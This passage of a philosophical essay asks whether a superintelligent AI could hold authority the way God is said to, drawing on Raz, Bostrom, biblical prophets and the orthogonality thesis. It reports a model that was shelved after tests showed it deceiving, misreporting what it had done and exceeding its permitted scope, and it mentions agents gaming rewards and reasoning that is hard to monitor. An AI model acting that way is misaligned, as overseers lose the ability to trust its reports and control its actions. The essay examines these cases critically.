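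Dung also draws some evidence from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system gets numerical rewards for what it does and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including foolish ones. Some systems trained on video games have learned to score points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could train all the abilities of a superintelligence using any reward they chose, and whether the argument applies to systems trained in other ways. So a superintelligence might turn out to be good, but its intelligence wouldn't guarantee that. A believer who says that God doesn't dominate us because he can't want to harm us couldn't say the same of such a machine.

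### Goodness that people have to check

God, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him, is good by definition, and so is a benevolent superintelligence. But if Swinburne is right, evidence that an omnipotent person made the universe is also evidence that this person is good. Evidence that a machine is superintelligent is no evidence that it is benevolent, if the orthogonality thesis is right.

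#### What developers found in 2026

OpenAI's experience with two models in 2026 shows how hard it is to establish an AI's character. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra, calling it the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). In its safety overview, OpenAI said that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was also harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so people had less insight into why it did better on the tests.

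On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended not to check back before going beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

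According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping a model within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. This looks more like Barta's trade-off than like two qualities that vary independently, because the persistence that helps a model finish a job can also lead it to exceed its limits.

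The inaccurate reports matter for the compliance thesis because Murphy's argument that people always have decisive reason to do what God commands depends on God being sincere. Theists think God can't be insincere, but a developer has to test each new version of a model for honesty, and a good result for one version doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

The tests also measure whether a model is a good assistant, not whether it would be a good ruler. A model that stays within its authorised scope is respecting limits somebody else set. Passing such a test is a reason to trust it with more work, but not evidence that it should set limits for others.

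#### A model that thinks it knows better

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its AI models to have, discusses a model that is confident it knows better than the people overseeing it. Anthropic accepts that the model might be right, and that the overseers might agree if they had the same evidence. The model may tell them that it disagrees, but the constitution asks it not to undermine their oversight, because they need to be able to trust it without having its evidence. Anthropic also warns that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without realising it.

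These are instructions to a model, and they leave open what people would owe a wiser one. But they fit Raz's requirement that people be able to recognise an authority. An adviser that was right but that nobody had grounds to believe would not meet it. God couldn't be mistaken about his own values, so the warning about training would make no sense if addressed to him.

How much evidence of an AI's benevolence people need before they obey it depends on what it tells them to do. Suppose the town by the river thinks its adviser is 95% likely to be benevolent. If the adviser tells people to spend the night on higher ground, they should probably go, because a false alarm would mean only a night away from home. If the adviser tells them to give it permanent control of the dam, they should probably refuse, because there is a 1 in 20 chance that it isn't benevolent. The compliance thesis about God,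 by contrast, covers every command, however much is at stake.

In one way an AI would be easier to check than God. Developers can test the same model in thousands of invented situations, whereas Deuteronomy tells Israel not to put God to the test. Bostrom suggests that an artificial agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so, which no human politician can do. If the technique worked, people might one day have better evidence of a machine's honesty than they have ever had of a ruler's, though they would still need to keep checking.

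### Makers, owners and copies

Theists think God depends on no one else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes him as the creator and sustainer of everything that might not have existed. An AI, however, depends on the people who trained it, the company that owns it and the staff who keep it running, so anyone it gives an order to can reasonably ask whose order it is.

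#### Who speaks for a god

Religious people have long had a version of this problem, because gods usually speak through human beings. Herodotus says that an exiled Athenian family bribed the priestess at Delphi to tell any Spartan who consulted her that Sparta must free Athens from its tyrants. The Spartans were friends of the tyrants but sent an army anyway, because they put the god's wishes before human ties. They tried to respect any right Apollo had to command them, but they ended up serving the family that paid the bribe.

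In the book of Jeremiah, the prophet Hananiah announces in God's name that Babylon's power will be broken within two years. Jeremiah, also speaking for God, says the opposite. Under the test in Deuteronomy, a prophecy that doesn't come true didn't come from God, but the people of Jerusalem had to decide what to do before the two years were up. Hobbes remarked that a man who says God spoke to him in a dream is saying only that he dreamed God spoke to him.

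An AI could avoid part of this problem by addressing everyone directly in the same words, and the town could keep a record of what it said. But the bribe at Delphi changed only what the priestess said, not what Apollo wanted, whereas the owner of an AI can retrain it to sincerely want whatever the owner chooses. People would then receive the AI's orders exactly as it gave them and still be carrying out the owner's wishes.

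Developers already make smaller adjustments of this kind. OpenAI says it trained Astra so that its refusals can be adjusted, making the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. This is a sensible precaution for a product that could help someone attack a computer network. But if a ruler had such a setting, whoever controlled it would share in the ruler's power.

This also affects the objection about domination. If God dominates us, nobody else is responsible for his power. But if a company could rewrite the AI that governed a town, a republican theorist would say that the company dominated the town, however kind the AI was. Although making the AI impossible to alter would end the company's control, it would also prevent anyone from correcting the AI. An elected body might have the power to alter it instead.

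#### Which adviser the town accepted

An AI could also exist in many copies. Bostrom points out that software agents could duplicate themselves exactly, swap memories, download skills and radically change their own personalities. He thinks a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons.

Suppose the town votes to accept its AI adviser's orders, and the company runs separate copies for the upper and lower town. The upper copy sees water rising behind the dam and orders the engineers to open it, while the lower copy sees families still in their homes and orders the engineers to keep it shut. The town voted for one adviser, and both copies have an equal claim to be that adviser. The townspeople could prevent the conflict by deciding in advance that only the copy in the town hall may give orders about the dam. That copy's authority would then come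 from its office, since the other copy is just as wise and good.

Updates raise the same difficulty over time. Bostrom suggests that for agents like these, keeping the same final goals might matter more to survival than keeping the same body or memories. By that standard, an updated adviser with the same goals would still be the adviser that the town accepted. But the town may also have accepted it for its honesty or caution, and an update could change those without changing its goals. An agreement with an AI would therefore need to say which version people had accepted and who was allowed to change it. The covenant at Sinai needed no such terms, because the God of the Bible does not change (Malachi 3:6).

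#### Rivals

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, so there may be more than one. Living with several would be more like living under Homer's gods than under the God of perfect-being theology. In the *Iliad*, Apollo helps the Trojans and Athena helps the Greeks, so a soldier on either side could be obeying a god. People who wanted to be ruled by an AI would have to explain which one to obey when AIs disagreed, a problem monotheists don't have. This could happen even if every AI was benevolent, because equally good rulers can give incompatible orders.

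### Which conclusions carry over

Luck's argument about freedom requires only that God have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, not that God be perfect. The same comparison supports an inference about authority in one direction, from God to the AI. If perfect goodness doesn't give God a right to command, a superintelligence can't get one from its own goodness, which would be no greater and much less certain. The same goes for knowledge and power.

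The inference assumes that if having more of a quality wouldn't give someone a right, having less of it can't either. A critic might object that a mayor whom voters can remove has authority, while on Alimi's view God, whom nobody can remove, rules unjustly. The mayor's limits would then seem to make his rule acceptable. But the mayor got his authority by winning an election, not by being only moderately good. The limits on his power help explain why the election could give him authority without making him a tyrant.

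So the inference covers only the authority an AI could get from being good, wise or powerful, and it doesn't rule out an AI getting authority in some other way. On Swan's theory, God has no general authority over people who never made a covenant with him. If those people put an AI in charge of their rivers, their decision could give it an authority over the rivers that God, on this theory, lacked.

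The inference doesn't work in reverse. If God has a right to command, what follows for an AI depends on where that right comes from. If it comes from having created us, nothing follows for an AI, since no AI created us. If Adams is right that obligations come from the demands of a loving God who shares a history with us, a recently built AI has no such history and might not be loving. If God has the right because he couldn't have been anything but good, an AI whose character came from training lacks that basis for a right.

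Raz's theory is the main exception, because it doesn't require perfection. If God has authority because his judgement helps people do what they already have reason to do, then an AI could have authority over any matter where it helped them in the same way and they could tell that it did. A good pharmacist could too, about drugs. This argument doesn't depend on the AI resembling God, so the differences between them don't weaken it. Darwall's objection, that giving reliable help doesn't entitle anyone to obedience, applies to the AI as much as to the pharmacist.

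God could also give an AI authority by appointing it, as many Christians have believed he appoints kings. A believer who accepted God's right to rule would then have a reason to obey the machine. But somebody would have to announce the appointment, and people would have to decide whether to believe it, as they did with Hananiah. If the announcement came from the machine itself, or from the company that owned it, they would have an obvious reason to doubt it.
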